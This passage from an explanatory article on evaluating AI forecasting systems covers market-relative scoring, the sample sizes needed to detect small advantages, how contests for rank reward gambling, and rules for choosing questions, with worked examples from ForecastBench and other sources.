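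All the models would have lost money, but this doesn't prove that their forecasts added nothing to the market's prices. The trader has to bet on every question, even when the model's forecast matches the price, and pays the exchange's costs each time. Betting on the market's own probabilities would have lost 10 cents per dollar. *Foresight Arena* objects more broadly to using profit as a score because it mixes forecasting skill with choices about when and how much to bet.

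Several models were more accurate than the market long before an event resolved, but the market was more accurate in the last few hours, when prices reacted quickly to news. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts made within three hours of resolution. Without this rule, the ranking would partly have measured who had the latest news.

### How many questions a small advantage needs

Most forecasters who beat the market will beat it by only a little, so scoring them against it requires many questions. If q is the event's true chance, the Alpha Score on one question has a variance of

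4q(1 − q)(m − p)².

The variance is zero for a forecaster who copies the market price, and it rises with the square of the forecaster's disagreement with that price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use it to calculate how many questions a benchmark needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They assume that the events are independent, that each has a 50% chance of happening, and that the forecaster always differs from the market by 15 percentage points.

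| True advantage | Questions needed | Rounds of seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

The smallest advantages may be easier to detect than this suggests, because a forecaster with a small advantage probably disagrees with the market by less than 15 points. If the market is off by 10 points on every question and she always reports the true chance, her advantage is 0.01 and about 620 questions are enough to detect it. More are needed if the questions are related, because 30 questions about one election contain much less information than 30 unrelated ones.

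Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which a forecaster clearly disagrees with the market. This raises her average advantage over the market but does little to make it easier to detect, because the questions on which she copied the market price add neither advantage nor noise.

The leaderboard in their paper is simulated and labels invented forecasters with the names of real models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, so its results are not evidence about those models. It does illustrate the problem of sample size. After 50 rounds, the best invented forecaster had an advantage of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036, too uncertain to distinguish from zero even though the simulation had given it real information.

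### Why first place rewards gambling

Even under a proper score, a contestant who wants first place may do better by gambling, especially when many questions depend on the same unknown event. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin.

An organizer secretly flips a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads two thirds of the time and one that lands heads one third of the time. Contestants must forecast a long series of flips of the chosen coin before seeing any of them. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%, because the two biases are equally likely. The table gives the expected log score per flip.

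| Forecast of heads | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two thirds | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always one third | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always one half | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second whichever coin the organizer chose, unless the series is short and the share of heads happens to fall between about 41.5% and 58.5%. With 100 flips, that happens about 4% of the time.

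An election can have the same effect as the hidden coin. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidency. An honest forecaster would estimate the probability of each answer under each possible winner, then average the estimates, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A gambler could answer every question as if one candidate were certain to win, and would score either very well or very badly. If many models bet on different candidates, one that bet on the winner will probably top the leaderboard.

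The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, said he chose his answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. He also tried to avoid making the same predictions as his competitors. If heads and tails are equally likely to win, and nine contestants bet on heads while one bets on tails, each of the nine has about a 5.6% chance of first place and the tenth has a 50% chance.

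Nobody has shown that language models gamble this way on purpose. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models are consistent enough to apply one assumption across hundreds of questions. But a developer who tries many versions of a system and keeps the best-scoring one can unintentionally select a version that gambled and got lucky. Scoring against the market doesn't help when everyone answers the same questions, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

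Testing over several separate periods does help. If each period has its own hidden coin, a gambler has to guess right in slightly more than three quarters of them to beat the honest forecaster. The chance of that is 50% with one period, 25% with two and 6% with four. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to differ between periods. If contestants make all their forecasts in September 2024, the same election affects every period.

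A large field of gamblers can still produce a winner. If 16 of them guess independently over four periods, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets all four right. The number of periods therefore has to grow with the number of contestants, and each new period can take months.

Organizers should also publish a range of plausible ranks for each forecaster. A common method is to draw a new sample of questions at random from those asked, rank everyone again, and repeat this thousands of times. But drawing individual questions doesn't show the risk a gambler took. With 1,000 flips of a coin that favoured heads, the gambler would score near −0.64 in every new sample, even though the score could have been −0.87. Drawing whole periods can show this risk, but only if there are enough of them.

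Early results need particular caution. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, only one still ranked above them, according to Good Judgment. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to the main leaderboard.

Contest organizers can base prizes on score instead of rank. If the prize rises in proportion to a proper score, an honest forecast earns the highest expected prize. But customers can still choose whichever model ranks first.

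### How to choose the questions

Rules for choosing questions can block some shortcuts that the scoring rule can't.

| Rule | Shortcut it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the set before outcomes are known | Guessing "yes" because the event made the news | Some questions turn out trivial or unanswerable |
| Require that every answer could be confirmed by the test date | Deducing the answer from the test date | Few questions with distant deadlines |
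| Choose at random whether "yes" means change | Leaning "no" | Some awkward negative wording |
| Use live questions | Recalling or finding the outcome | Weeks or months of waiting |

ForecastBench follows the first and last rules, since Karger and colleagues include only questions with no known answer when forecasters submit. But even when the questions are fixed in advance, organizers can reward a shortcut by publishing scores before the deadlines. Suppose 1,000 questions ask whether different events will happen within a year, and each event has a 20% chance of happening, at a constant rate over the year. After six months, about 106 questions have resolved, all of them "yes". On those, someone who always says 100% has a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest forecaster who says 20% scores 0.64. By the end of the year, the person who always says 100% scores about 0.80, and the honest forecaster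 scores about 0.16.

The requirement that every answer could be confirmed prevents this too, if organizers hold back each score until the question's deadline. But it also reduces the number of usable questions, which is a serious problem in backtests because the supply is already shrinking. Developers now release models sooner after the end of their training data, which leaves fewer months of events to ask about. Organizers also discard many questions when they try to remove trivial ones. A common filter requires a minimum number of human forecasters, but from July 2024 more than half of the questions that resolved on Manifold each month had fewer than 12. Paleka and colleagues found that such filters also remove many reasonable questions, especially short-term ones.

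Randomizing whether "yes" means change or no change still leaves a reward for predicting the status quo. Suppose each question has a 20% chance of change. If "yes" always means change, the best constant forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.16. If "yes" means change in only half the questions, that score worsens to 0.25. But someone who reads the wording and gives change a 20% chance every time still scores 0.16.

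Whether "yes" means change has to be chosen at random for each question, not for each template. ForecastBench's templates differ in this respect, but a forecaster can learn the usual answer for each template. Organizers can avoid clumsy negatives by asking whether a minister will "still be in office" instead of whether she will "not resign". Otherwise, models that misread negative sentences would lose points for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

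Organizers can reduce the reward for predicting the status quo by choosing questions where change is a real possibility. If the average chance of change is 40% instead of 20%, a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of change on every question scores 0.24, only 0.01 better than always saying 50%. Organizers can use market prices to choose such questions before the outcomes are known. But excluding prices near 0% or 100% would remove half of ForecastBench's market questions, along with any chance to reward a forecaster who realizes that an event priced at 3% is really 30% likely. Scoring unlikely events separately would keep that reward.

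Live questions prevent most leakage, but they don't stop forecasters from copying prices or using base rates. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* backtest on interest rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. According to the system's explanation for one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that can search the web could do the same on live questions.

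The biggest drawback of live tournaments is the delay in getting results. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasting agent was leading 163 bots in a live Metaculus tournament at the time, calls live rankings "the slowest feedback loop in AI". The company developed its agent mostly on questions that had already resolved, and treats the live results as the real test.

A short live test may still have too few questions to show which forecaster is better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two resolved rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers acknowledged some leakage in the search results, so they also ran a live test against market prices, but they said its 64 questions were too few to tell the system and the market apart. Under the assumptions behind Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's table, a 64-question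 test can reliably detect an advantage only if it is at least about 0.047, which is more than twice the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench.
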